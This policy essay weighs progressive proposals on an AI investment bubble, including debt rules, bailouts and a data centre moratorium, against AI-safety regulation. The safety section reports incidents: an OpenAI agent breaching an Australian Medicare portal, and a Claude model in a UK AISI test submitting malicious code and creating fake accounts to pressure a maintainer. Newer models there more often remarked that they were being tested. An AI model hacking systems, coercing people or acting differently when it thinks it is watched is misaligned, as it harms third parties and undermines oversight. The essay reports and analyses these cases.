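Better unemployment benefits would help people through a crash but would not make one less likely. The two main progressive proposals for preventing a crash are to expose or ban the riskiest ways of financing the AI boom, and to stop building data centres until Congress passes stricter laws. A halt to construction is easier to explain and has more visible public support, but it could cause the recession that people worried about a bubble want to avoid.

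### Ramzanali's plan

Ramzanali wrote *After the AI Crash*, the most detailed progressive plan, so that Congress would have reforms ready for a crash. He thinks Congress wrote the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 crisis, too hastily. The largest banks have grown since then. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the government came to its aid, although the bank wasn't on the official list of institutions that could endanger the whole financial system.

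In the milder of the two crashes Ramzanali describes, most of the damage stays within the technology industry, as it did in 2000. The big cloud companies find it harder to borrow, so they stop building data centres, lay off staff and cut research. Some of the smaller firms that rent out chips go bankrupt. Savers also lose money, as they did in the dot-com crash, when seven in ten 401(k) accounts (American workplace retirement accounts) lost a fifth or more of their value. In the worse crash, losses also reach banks, insurers and investment funds, which then lend less to businesses unconnected to AI.

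His proposals fall into eight groups:

1. Congress would ban suppliers from buying shares in their own customers, large loans that hide where the money came from, and arrangements that keep a listed company's debts out of its accounts. It would also end state and local subsidies for data centres.
2. The Justice Department would prosecute any fraud that contributed to the crash. Ramzanali says there is no evidence of criminal fraud today.
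3. Governments would buy bankrupt data centres cheaply and run them as a public cloud.
4. Public money would replace corporate funding for AI research in fields such as medicine and weather forecasting.
5. Unemployed people would get larger benefits for longer, and programmes such as food aid would drop their work requirements. A public jobs programme would hire software developers and designers to work for government.
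6. Companies that make AI software would have to give up their data centres and chip businesses.
7. A new agency would regulate digital markets, with utility-style rules for chips, cloud computing and AI models.
8. Congress would ban advertising, prices and wages based on surveillance of individuals.

Ramzanali presents most of these proposals as responses to a crash, but he says Congress could pass them now, which might prevent or soften one. The financial rules need to come early, because a ban on hidden debt limits losses only if it takes effect before the loans are made. Yet he proposes banning circular deals in the event that they help cause a crash, when the damage would already be done. He answers the objection that this ban would deprive AI of funding by arguing that chipmakers would pay their spare profits to shareholders, who could still invest in AI but would probably spread their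 money more widely.

The sixth proposal could make the debt problem worse. Ramzanali compares it to the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banks from investment banks. Alphabet would probably have to sell Google Cloud, and Microsoft would have to separate from Azure, its cloud business. He expects independent cloud companies to have less reason to subsidise AI. But they would also lose the profits from search advertising and office software, which have paid for much of the building so far. They would have to build less or borrow more, and he wants to prevent more borrowing.

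His public cloud would get buildings and power connections that last for decades, but the chips, which make up most of the cost, would already be several years old. The public jobs programme is too narrow for a crash, because a crash would put electricians and hotel workers out of work as well as programmers.

The proposal on work requirements addresses a problem that other plans overlook. States can ask to suspend these requirements in areas with very high unemployment, but Ramzanali points out that job losses in an AI crash may be concentrated in certain occupations rather than certain places. An unemployed programmer could therefore lose food aid because other employers in the area are still hiring.

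### Terms for a rescue

Ramzanali opposes any bailout of AI firms, related technology companies or the financial firms hurt by their failure. If the government helps a company, he wants the public to receive something of equal value in return, such as shares. In their House resolution, Casar and Waters also oppose a bailout.

The case for ruling out a rescue in advance is that lenders who expect one take bigger risks. OpenAI's finance chief said in late 2025 that she hoped the federal government might guarantee financing for data centres and chips. The company then backed away from the remark, and the White House rejected the idea. Ramzanali also cites J.P. Morgan analysts who worked out how much of the boom each financial market could fund and labelled the remaining $1.4 trillion a need for "Alternative Capital/Government".

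A promise not to rescue anyone is hard to believe, because even if it is written into law, a later Congress can reverse it in a panic. The promise is easier to keep for AI companies than for banks, because a new owner can buy a bankrupt company's data centre and keep it running, whereas businesses everywhere lose their loans if several large banks run short of capital at once. A strict refusal to help "affected financial firms" could therefore turn the milder of the two crashes Ramzanali describes into the worse one.

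His condition about shares could solve this problem if the government sets a fair price. Suppose a failing bank needs $10 billion and its existing shares are worth only $2 billion. The government should receive about 83% of the bank, because it would have supplied $10 billion of the $12 billion total. The old shareholders would bear most of the loss, and the bank could go on lending. But in a panic, the bank's owners would press for a better deal, so Congress would do well to set the valuation method beforehand.

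Shares in AI companies would also create a conflict of interest. A government that owned a third of an AI company would lose money whenever it regulated the company strictly.

### Protecting savers and electricity customers

Ramzanali wants companies to disclose publicly how they finance every data centre. He reports that special-purpose vehicles hold at least $120 billion of debt that doesn't appear on technology companies' books. One such vehicle owns Meta's Louisiana data centre. Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, singled out the accounting for that project as a critical matter before approving it.

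Another of his examples shows why a lender would want to know more. Two smaller companies are building an $8 billion data centre, and Anthropic will be its customer. J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs are financing it, and Google has guaranteed the financing. Google also owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power. If Anthropic failed, Google could lose money as an investor, a supplier and a guarantor. A pension fund that owned Google shares and some of the data centre's debt might think it had spread its risks, even though both investments depended on Anthropic.

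Disclosure would help pension trustees avoid such mistakes, but it would help people with 401(k)s less, because their main risk is a fall in the shares of companies that already publish their accounts.

The Spectator Australia's *Inside the Democrats' AI skepticism* (2026) warns that if AI demand falters, households could end up paying for the power plants and lines that utilities are building for data centres. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on equipment for one data centre and plans to recover the cost in equal payments over 20 years. If the data centre closes after five years, the utility still has $750 million to recover, even without interest. Spread over a million households, that is $750 each, unless the utility finds another customer for the power.

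The article recommends making AI companies guarantee payment for the infrastructure they need. In January 2026 Texas was considering a bill that required large electricity users to show a long-term financial commitment, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and colleagues were investigating whether households were paying costs that data centres should have paid. A chip-rental firm that goes bankrupt can't honour its guarantee, so regulators would need cash in advance or a guarantee from a bank.

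### The federal moratorium bill

In December 2025, Sanders called for a national halt to data centre building. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York described their bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by his office. Sanders introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate as the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

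The bill would stop companies from building new AI data centres and from upgrading existing ones. Construction already under way could not "proceed". The halt would cover any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It would also cover any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips.

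The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them;
- workers share in the gains from AI, through policies to prevent job displacement and to spread the companies' wealth;
- new data centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
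- affected communities can reject a data centre;
- data centres receive no government subsidies and create union jobs.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. The bill sets no test for whether a policy prevents displacement, and the national statistics aren't good enough to provide one. In practice, the moratorium would end when Congress voted to end it, and a later Congress could do that without meeting any of the conditions.

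The moratorium would give the AI industry a reason to want legislation, because companies could no longer keep building if Congress did nothing. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators could keep the halt in place even if a majority thought the conditions for lifting it had been met.

The bill is a weak response to the bubble. Its opening pages quote technology executives on lost jobs and the danger to humanity, and none of its conditions for ending the halt concerns debt. Its one financial provision would make the Energy Department report every quarter on "all financial vehicles" behind each data centre, along with the centre's energy and water use, emissions, wages and jobs. This is close to the disclosure Ramzanali wants, and Congress could pass that provision without stopping any construction.

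Another provision would ban exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws that meet all the conditions, so American chipmakers could lose most of their foreign AI customers at the same time as their domestic ones.

When the sponsors announced the moratorium bill, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, carried by PBS News, 2026). *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) lists nine cosponsors for the version she introduced in June, a small number compared with the membership of the Progressive Caucus. Like the Warner–Hawley bill, the moratorium bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

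### New York's pause and the November votes

New York has gone further than Congress. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed an order that pauses state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the pause will last until a state agency finishes studying how data centres affect the electricity grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, though the order sets no deadline.

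The order is much milder than the federal bill. It exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* adds that the order doesn't apply to local permits or to developers whose state applications were already complete. The state legislature had passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt threshold, and the Rockland County Business Journal expected Hochul to veto it. She was also talking with legislators about ending data centres' tax breaks.

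New York's moratorium immediately halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of roughly $41 billion per gigawatt, chips included, that would pay for about a quarter of a gigawatt. By May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center*. Developers often request power at more sites than they will use, so the queue exaggerates what they would have built. The state also hadn't attracted the largest data centres before the order, as ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) notes.

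Other states may follow. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium earlier in the year, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Mills's elected successor, Hannah Pingree, and Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, have both called for a pause. Developers are building heavily in Georgia, so a pause there would matter far more than New York's.

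Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local measures on ballots in ten states on November 3, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Voters backed restrictions or opposed new data centres in all but Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centres. Several Ohio towns banned data centres outright, and others banned those above 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community will now require a public vote on any development that costs more than $450 million.

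Published counts differ. CNBC also counted 41 measures in ten states, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Another count is 47, and Ruddock writes that 13 states voted, linking to a list of data centre measures for all of 2026. The higher figures may include other dates or use a broader definition. The count of 41 is better for November 3 because both outlets tie it to local measures on that day.

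Some of the measures were only advisory, and opponents tend to get a measure on the ballot where they are already well organised. Still, the industry lost nearly everywhere, and Ruddock reports that several Ohio bans won about 70% of the vote or more. A poll in October found that 71% of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

These votes provide little evidence about the bubble. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger about electricity costs and pollution. A town's ban may also just move a data centre, and the debt that finances it, to another county. Local bans would shrink the boom only if developers ran out of other places with enough electricity.

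### Would a halt cause a recession?

In late November 2026, an interviewer on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* told Sanders that stopping all AI data centres tomorrow would cause an immediate recession. Sanders replied that "maybe they should have thought about that" before putting so much money into a technology whose own makers say it could be very dangerous. "Reap what you sow," he added, as quoted in *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* (Tangermann, 2026). He agreed that AI significantly affects the economy, and in the quoted passage he neither disputed the prediction nor said what he would do about a recession.

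Conservatives treated this as a confession, for example in *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession* (Bolt, 2026). The reply is a poor economic argument because, although AI companies and their shareholders would lose a lot of money, so would electricians who had no say in the investment and hotel workers whose customers stopped travelling.

Sanders could have challenged the premise instead, since Furman and Chinn both doubt that a fall in data centre spending alone would cause a recession. But an abrupt legal halt would be worse than an ordinary fall in orders.

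A law that stopped every data centre project in the country and most exports of AI chips would presumably frighten investors far more than the midterm results did. If share prices fell by 30%, as in Baker's example, a recession would be likely.

The other is its effect on loans. In the earlier example, a data centre company couldn't repay its loan on time because its customers arrived two years late. A two-year halt just before the data centre opened would have the same result, turning a sound investment into a bad debt.

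Some lenders would gain, however. Computing power is already scarce, and a halt would make it scarcer. Owners of finished data centres could charge more, which would make loans to them safer, at least until their chips wore out and the ban on upgrades stopped them from installing better ones. The losses would fall mainly on unfinished projects, chipmakers and builders, while AI companies and their customers would pay higher prices.

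The technology industry says that halts mean fewer local jobs and help China. The Spectator Australia argues that a moratorium would drive AI development overseas. Its article predates the bill, whose export ban would make it harder to build abroad with American chips but wouldn't stop China from using its own. A halt could also harm the households it is supposed to protect, because utilities have already started building for data centres that might never open.

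### A smaller boom and a smaller crash

The best economic defence of a moratorium is that the boom will end anyway and will do more damage the longer it lasts. Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission under President Biden, expects investment to fall, as it has after earlier technologies. He told CNN that the only question is whether the result will be "a soft recession or something more dramatic". Gensler's and Ramzanali's reasoning could support a moratorium, though neither argues for one on these grounds.

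Furman's model allows a rough test of whether to halt data centre building. This building now supports about 170,000 jobs, and will support about 600,000 by the end of 2028 if spending keeps rising quickly. Suppose a halt today would certainly eliminate the 170,000 jobs, while waiting would put the 600,000 at risk from a crash. On those figures alone, a halt is worthwhile if the chance of a crash by then is above about 28% (170,000 divided by 600,000).

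This calculation makes a halt look better than it is, though someone who considers a crash likely might find it persuasive. The calculation leaves out the work people would have until 2028, the usefulness of the data centres, and the immediate fall in share prices that a halt would cause.

The argument supports slowing the boom much better than it supports stopping it. If data centre spending stayed at the share of GDP it is on course to reach by the end of 2026, about 430,000 jobs would depend on it in late 2028 instead of 600,000. Fewer people would then lose their jobs in a crash, and nobody would have to lose one today. Ending subsidies would help slow the boom. Ruddock cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost the state nearly $3.3 billion, and Ramzanali reports that a project in Missouri can avoid all state and local sales tax by investing $25 million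 and creating ten jobs.

Workers would also need other projects to work on. The AI Now Institute, the research group that Myers West co-leads, argues in *Promote an Economic Agenda That Decenters AI* that the US can't build a sustainable economy around one concentrated industry. AI companies accounted for more than 80% of US stock market gains in 2025, and shares make up nearly 30% of households' net worth. The group wants investment in industries that provide good jobs, and stronger rules against concentrated corporate power.

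This agenda is very general, since it doesn't name the industries. But Furman's finding that other construction has declined during the boom suggests there is work to return to. Builders could move to housing or electricity projects as data centre work slowed if Congress had those projects ready to start, but the moratorium bill contains no programme to prepare them.

### Reducing debt without stopping construction

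Financial rules could make a crash less harmful without stopping construction. Suppose the company in the example had to pay for half of its $10 billion data centre itself, and so borrowed $5 billion instead of $8 billion. If its customers came two years late, it would still repay the loan in the fifth year. If competition halved its revenue from the start, it would be about $13 million short after five years, instead of $4.4 billion. The owners would earn less than they had hoped, but the lenders would get all or nearly all of their money back.

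Ramzanali proposes disclosure rather than a limit of this kind. Disclosure would reduce debt only if it led lenders to charge more or refuse to lend. Bank supervisors could go further by requiring banks to hold more capital against loans to data centres and to the private credit funds that finance them. Such a rule would not apply to funds that don't borrow from banks, so covering them would probably take a new law.

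| Measure | Effect on debt | Effect on building | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of data centre financing | Risky borrowers may pay more or get less | Continues, except where lenders withdraw | Bad news could itself start a sell-off |
| Limits on borrowing | Falls directly | Slows where owners lack cash | Lending may move to funds that nobody supervises |
| Payment guarantees to utilities | Little change | Continues at higher cost | A bankrupt company can't honour its guarantee |
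| An end to subsidies | Falls if companies build less | Slows somewhat | States compete to attract projects |
| Local bans | Little change nationally | Moves elsewhere | Other towns may welcome the project |
| Federal moratorium | New borrowing falls, but loans on unfinished projects go bad | Stops | It could cause the crash |

Financial rules carry some of the same danger as a moratorium. If disclosure showed that pension funds held many bad loans, lenders might withdraw from good projects too. A strict limit on borrowing would hit companies such as CoreWeave hardest, and their failure could spread. Regulators can reduce this risk by applying limits only to new loans and phasing them in, whereas the moratorium would stop existing projects on the day it became law.

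For someone whose main worry is the bubble, debt rules are a better choice than a moratorium on data centres, because they limit the borrowing that could spread losses beyond shareholders and still allow useful data centres. They would not address noise, water use or the pace of AI development, which are the reasons most supporters of a moratorium give, including safety advocates.

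## Economic risk and AI safety as reasons to regulate

Many progressives want laws against both the economic harms of AI and its safety risks. But Congress passes few major bills in a year, and a bill written for one purpose often does little for another, so it matters which danger lawmakers have in mind. For example, limits on borrowing would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a government database, and safety tests would not help a clerk whose employer replaces her with software.

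### The dangers side by side

The economic case covers lost jobs and a crash, which differ enough to need separate columns.

| | Lost jobs | A crash | Unsafe AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Probably young office workers first, perhaps many others later | Shareholders and lenders, then workers in many industries | So far, the owners of systems that AI breaks into; at worst, everyone |
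| How soon | Probably already, on a modest scale | At any time, with many loans due in 2029 and 2030 | Small incidents already; nobody knows when or whether a catastrophe would come |
| Can people recover? | Lost income, yes; lost careers, only partly | Mostly, over several years | From small incidents, usually; from extinction or permanent loss of control, no |
| Best evidence | Payroll records and surveys, with the cause uncertain | Company accounts and past crashes | Investigations and tests; for a catastrophe, expert judgement |
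| Legal tools | Unemployment insurance, public jobs, bargaining rights | Disclosure and limits on debt | Tests before release, incident reporting, power to halt development |

Companies and governments documented many AI safety failures in 2026. Critics often call the safety case for regulation speculative, which is fair for extinction but not for these smaller failures. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

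In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it reports that when it replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, however, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

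Neither incident shows that AI is about to escape human control. The damage was small, and the institute ran its test with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to judge.

But the institute could replay the same situation with one fact changed and see whether the model behaved differently. The argument about jobs lacks this kind of evidence, because nobody can rerun Block's year without AI to see whether the company would still have dismissed 4,000 people.

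The safety evidence is weaker than the economic evidence on the size of the danger. Economists can measure the employment gap among young workers, even though they don't know how much of it AI caused. Safety researchers can often find out what caused a particular break-in, but they can't calculate the probability of a catastrophe from small break-ins, however many there are.

Some reported incidents are poor evidence even of small failures. Bernie Sanders told the Senate in December that recent outages in banking, air travel and email might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns". The Trump administration says they were not major coordinated cyberattacks, according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). Until investigators establish what happened, the Medicare breach is a much better example.

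### What waiting would cost

If Congress waits three years and then learns that AI has been displacing clerks, it can still raise benefits, create jobs and tax the companies that gained. The clerks would have lost income and perhaps a career, and money would make up for only part of that. Most jobs lost in a crash eventually return, whereas an extinction would leave nobody to help.

The philosopher David Chalmers told the journalist Garrison Lovely that a 5% chance of human-level AI is enough reason to worry about it. Lovely quotes him in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024), a cover story for Jacobin.

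The United States has about 340 million people, so a law that reduced the chance of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point would save 340,000 American lives on average, a benefit few economic measures could match.

Nobody has measured either the risk or how much a given law would reduce it. In a 2022 survey that Lovely cites, nearly half of machine learning researchers saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. These researchers know the technology, but their figures are personal judgements, like Amodei's forecast of unemployment. The effect of the law gets less attention but may matter more, because a test that every company can easily pass would save no lives, however large the risk.

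Like the case for AI safety regulation, the case for preparing early for mass job displacement asks governments to act on a harm that is likely enough to plan for but not certain. Progressives who accept this reasoning about jobs can't dismiss it about safety just because the harm is unproven. They can still argue that one danger is more likely, or that they know better how to reduce it.

### Does fear of extinction help the industry?

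Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute has called talk of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival, "a play to take all the air out of the room". She thinks its purpose is to prevent meaningful action in the present. People who agree with her say that the warnings also serve as advertising, because a product that could destroy the world must be extremely powerful. They add that lawmakers who plan for a future catastrophe neglect people AI already harms, such as borrowers denied loans by biased software.

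The complaint that warnings about AI serve as advertising fits warnings about jobs better than warnings about extinction. An employer might well pay for software that can replace half its clerks, but few customers want software that might kill them. Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of AI safety research, told Lovely that fear of extinction is "a very anti-industry belief to have". She said the law should restrict companies very stringently if they are building something that will kill everyone.

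Lovely also examined who signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the nearly 700 signatories were academics. Only one ran a publicly traded company, and none worked for Amazon, Apple or IBM. This is good evidence that the big technology companies weren't behind the statement. It is weaker evidence that the leading AI labs weren't, because OpenAI's Sam Altman and the heads of other top labs signed it.

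The complaint about neglect has more support. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies discriminatory AI, suggested to Lovely that if the technology giants have to be blamed for a danger, they would prefer it to be "abstract and long-term in timeline". Laws can also favor restricting future systems over existing ones. In 2023, President Biden ordered companies to share safety test results, but only for models that were probably larger than any trained by then. Myers West called such thresholds a "massive carveout". Markus Anderljung of GovAI wanted some rules for existing models too, but thought requirements on future ones would be much easier to impose politically. A safety law can therefore pass with little resistance because it doesn't yet restrict anyone.

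Relations between the two camps have also been poor. Google forced out Timnit Gebru in 2020 after a dispute over the "stochastic parrots" paper she wrote with Emily Bender and others. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting her, but Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked there, did not. When CNN asked him why, after he had left the company, he said her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over. A union organiser could reasonably see that as a failure of solidarity.

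Lovely's strongest reply to critics who call AI risk a distraction is that companies also profit from delaying regulation. Altman asked Congress to regulate AI in May 2023. But Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was influential in an unsuccessful campaign to keep models like ChatGPT out of the European Union's AI law, and Altman briefly threatened to leave the EU if its rules became too onerous. By November he said that current models didn't need heavy regulation and that the next couple of generations probably wouldn't either. Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, says the industry has spent more than $185 million, which he describes as an effort to make sure that government does nothing. If left-wing critics persuade Congress that the danger is imaginary, AI companies will escape some of the strictest laws anyone has proposed for them.

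Raji and Lovely could both be right. A company may like vague warnings about the distant future and still oppose a rule that takes effect next year. Sanders tried to exploit this gap in August 2026 with a letter, published by his Senate office, reminding AI executives of their own promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause or delay new models if they outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. Meta and OpenAI each said in 2025 that they would stop development under certain conditions. Congress could turn such promises into legal duties and let someone other than the company decide when the conditions are met.

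Sanders has not talked less about jobs since taking up AI safety, which is some evidence that safety talk doesn't crowd out other subjects. In the December speech he also warned about "the possible loss of many millions of jobs", as Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Greg Casar, who wrote a bill with him to ban the most advanced AI, also opposes bailouts and wants to tax AI to pay for jobs. But both politicians are unusually committed, and the party as a whole has shifted its attention towards cyberattacks and loss of control since July. The incidents of the summer and autumn probably explain much of that shift, but Congress has limited time, so safety could still displace other subjects there.

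Parts of Lovely's January 2024 essay are out of date. He wrote that the left had been "conspicuously quiet" about extinction, which is no longer true of Sanders or Casar. Several sceptics, including Myers West, told him they saw no convincing evidence that AI systems were becoming more autonomous, a view that the incidents of 2026 have made outdated. Lovely also discloses that he once received a grant from a fund that Open Philanthropy supports, for work at a news organisation that covers New York politics. This doesn't refute his arguments, but readers who ask what AI executives gain from their warnings should ask the same of him.

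### Extinction as a labour issue

Lovely argues to socialists that the product investors want most is also the one safety researchers fear most. AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system at least as good as people at almost any intellectual task. An obedient AGI would be the employer's ideal worker, because it would need no wages or bathroom breaks and could not join a union. It would also work faster than people, and its owner could make millions of copies. If such a system pursued its own goals, those same qualities would make it very hard to stop.

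Lovely expects competition to push companies to give AI more and more decisions, because those that do will make more money. Cotra told him that a perfectly efficient market economy would end up with no people in it, since people are "just very inefficient creatures for making money". She thinks that if the outcome is good for people, it will be because they started with the power and shaped the system to suit human values.

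This gives unions a reason to care about control of AI beyond everyone's interest in survival. Workers have bargaining power because employers need them. If software does most of the work, strikes lose much of their force, and people whose labour nobody needs may find it harder to win concessions from employers or government. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a This Is Hell! interview about the essay, Lovely said that a true AGI would mean far fewer jobs but more production, so who gets the surplus would become a political question. OpenAI had pledged to pass its investors' returns above a certain limit to its non-profit, but he saw no mechanism to make it share that money with the world.

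The risk of human extinction from AI is a class issue because a small number of owners and executives decide to take it and would collect most of the gains, while everyone else shares the possible loss without having agreed to it. It is an unusual class issue, since extinction would kill the shareholders too. Lovely's 2026 book, *Obsolete*, puts the labour argument first. According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), the book treats the replacement of human workers as a problem of political economy and points out that AI companies are remarkably candid about wanting it.

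### What an economic focus would leave out

Lovely also warned that socialists who ignored what future AI systems could do were "ceding their seat at the table". Executives and engineers would then write the rules for the most dangerous systems alone. Even if Congress passed every proposal for better benefits, stronger unions and safer lending, an AI agent could still break into a health portal, and none of those laws would require its developer to report the breach or fix the model.

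One reply is that economic power is itself a danger to humanity's future. The programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* (Butterick) that AI could do irreversible political damage just by working as intended, without any malfunction or malicious user. It could strengthen existing trends, above all the concentration of capital, until liberal democracy gave way to something else. If he is right, the table above understates the economic danger, because a society might be unable to reverse the damage through taxes or elections.

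Economic laws could also help safety laws pass. Companies with smaller profits have less to spend on lobbying, and a campaign about wages can recruit voters who aren't interested in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

This is a good argument for economic regulation, but such laws wouldn't regulate the AI models themselves. Taxing an AI company more doesn't test whether its model will follow instructions. Splitting the company in two could create rivals that race each other and test their models less. Someone has to examine the models, and neither labour inspectors nor bank supervisors have the staff or the legal power to do it.

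### Where the aims coincide and where they part

Slower development would give workers more time to adapt and researchers more time to make AI safe. But a pause on more capable models would leave today's models in use. American workers still do about 94% of their work without AI, so employers could go on finding ways to replace people with them for years.

A halt to data centre building would limit the computing power available for all purposes, so AI would cost more and fewer tasks would be worth automating. That would slow job displacement by existing models. But a company could still train a more dangerous model by moving computers from serving customers to research, so the halt would protect less against loss of control than its supporters may expect.

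Rules on debt could help safety. A company that must double its revenue every year to repay its lenders has a strong reason to release a model before it finishes testing. A developer at a leading AI lab told Lovely that investors push for profit even where the leadership cares little about money. This pressure could grow during a crash, when a company short of cash might cut its safety staff before its sales staff.

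Whistleblower protection is another shared interest. Gebru, who dislikes the AI safety movement, has called for it, and so has a GovAI paper on regulating the most advanced models. A good law could cover an engineer who knows a model failed its tests, an accountant who finds hidden debt, and a manager who knows AI had nothing to do with a layoff.

Testing rules do nothing for wages, and they might speed up displacement. Many employers hold back because they don't trust AI with important work. If a government agency certified that a model was safe, some of them would feel confident enough to replace staff with it. Job protections don't help control AI either, since a union contract can keep claims clerks employed while a laboratory elsewhere trains a model that nobody can contain.

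The causes can also conflict over timing. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype may prefer to wait, expecting that investors will soon lose patience and development will slow by itself, whereas strict laws passed now could trigger the crash and be blamed for it. Safety advocates want to act before the models improve, since a test is of little use once a dangerous system is out of control. The conflict is much smaller for people who worry about a bubble because of debt, since they can accept that AI works and is becoming dangerous.

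Unions face this conflict. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, complained in June that too few politicians put workers at the centre of AI policy. Yet other leaders at the federation's convention opposed the data centre moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). The moratorium would slow AI partly by stopping construction work, and many of the builders who would lose their jobs are union members.

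### Sanders's "national emergency"

Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor on Wednesday, December 2, 2026. Giella's article gives the day as Tuesday, but Gioino and Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, both give it as Wednesday, and Curi reported on the speech that morning, before Sanders gave it. Sanders had already told the Senate on February 25 that AI and robotics had begun the most profound technological revolution in history (Congressional Record, 2026).

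The declaration had no legal force, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency. It is mainly of interest because it shows how his emphasis had changed. The report his staff released in October 2025 was about lost jobs. In December 2026 he still listed jobs, along with privacy, democracy and children's wellbeing, but his greatest fear was that AI could "threaten the very existence of humanity".

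Sanders based part of his argument on product safety. He said that the government would investigate a manufacturer whose toy killed children, and that every state would close a restaurant that made its customers sick. This comparison supports inspections and recalls, but it gives less support to a permanent ban on something nobody has built. Such a ban needs the argument that some harms can't be undone, which Sanders also made, saying he "would rather be safe than sorry".

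Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

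The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January. He will then lead the committee on health, education and labour, where he can call hearings on AI and jobs, but whether his safety bill advances will probably depend on colleagues.

Support for stricter AI rules crosses party lines. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, a 2026 statement with backers on the left and the right, opposes a race for superintelligence and demands that people share widely in AI's economic gains. Jacobin's review of *Obsolete* mentions other odd alliances, such as Elon Musk siding with the Service Employees International Union against Nancy Pelosi. Such coalitions can agree on general principles more easily than on specific policies such as tax rates.

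### What voters fear and what candidates will say

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% thought advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of job opportunities.

Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. "Moderate" could mean very different probabilities to different people, perhaps 1% to one person and 30% to another.

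These questions can't show which fear is greater, because people could agree with all of them. Polls that make people choose or rank their concerns give different results. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports one in which 29% said their biggest concern was higher electricity costs, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job loss as AI improves. But the poll also asked about data centres and their effect on energy prices, which may have made people think of their bills. *What’s scaring people about AI?* by Travis M. describes a study of 16 concerns in which misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came well ahead of the rest, including job loss and extinction.

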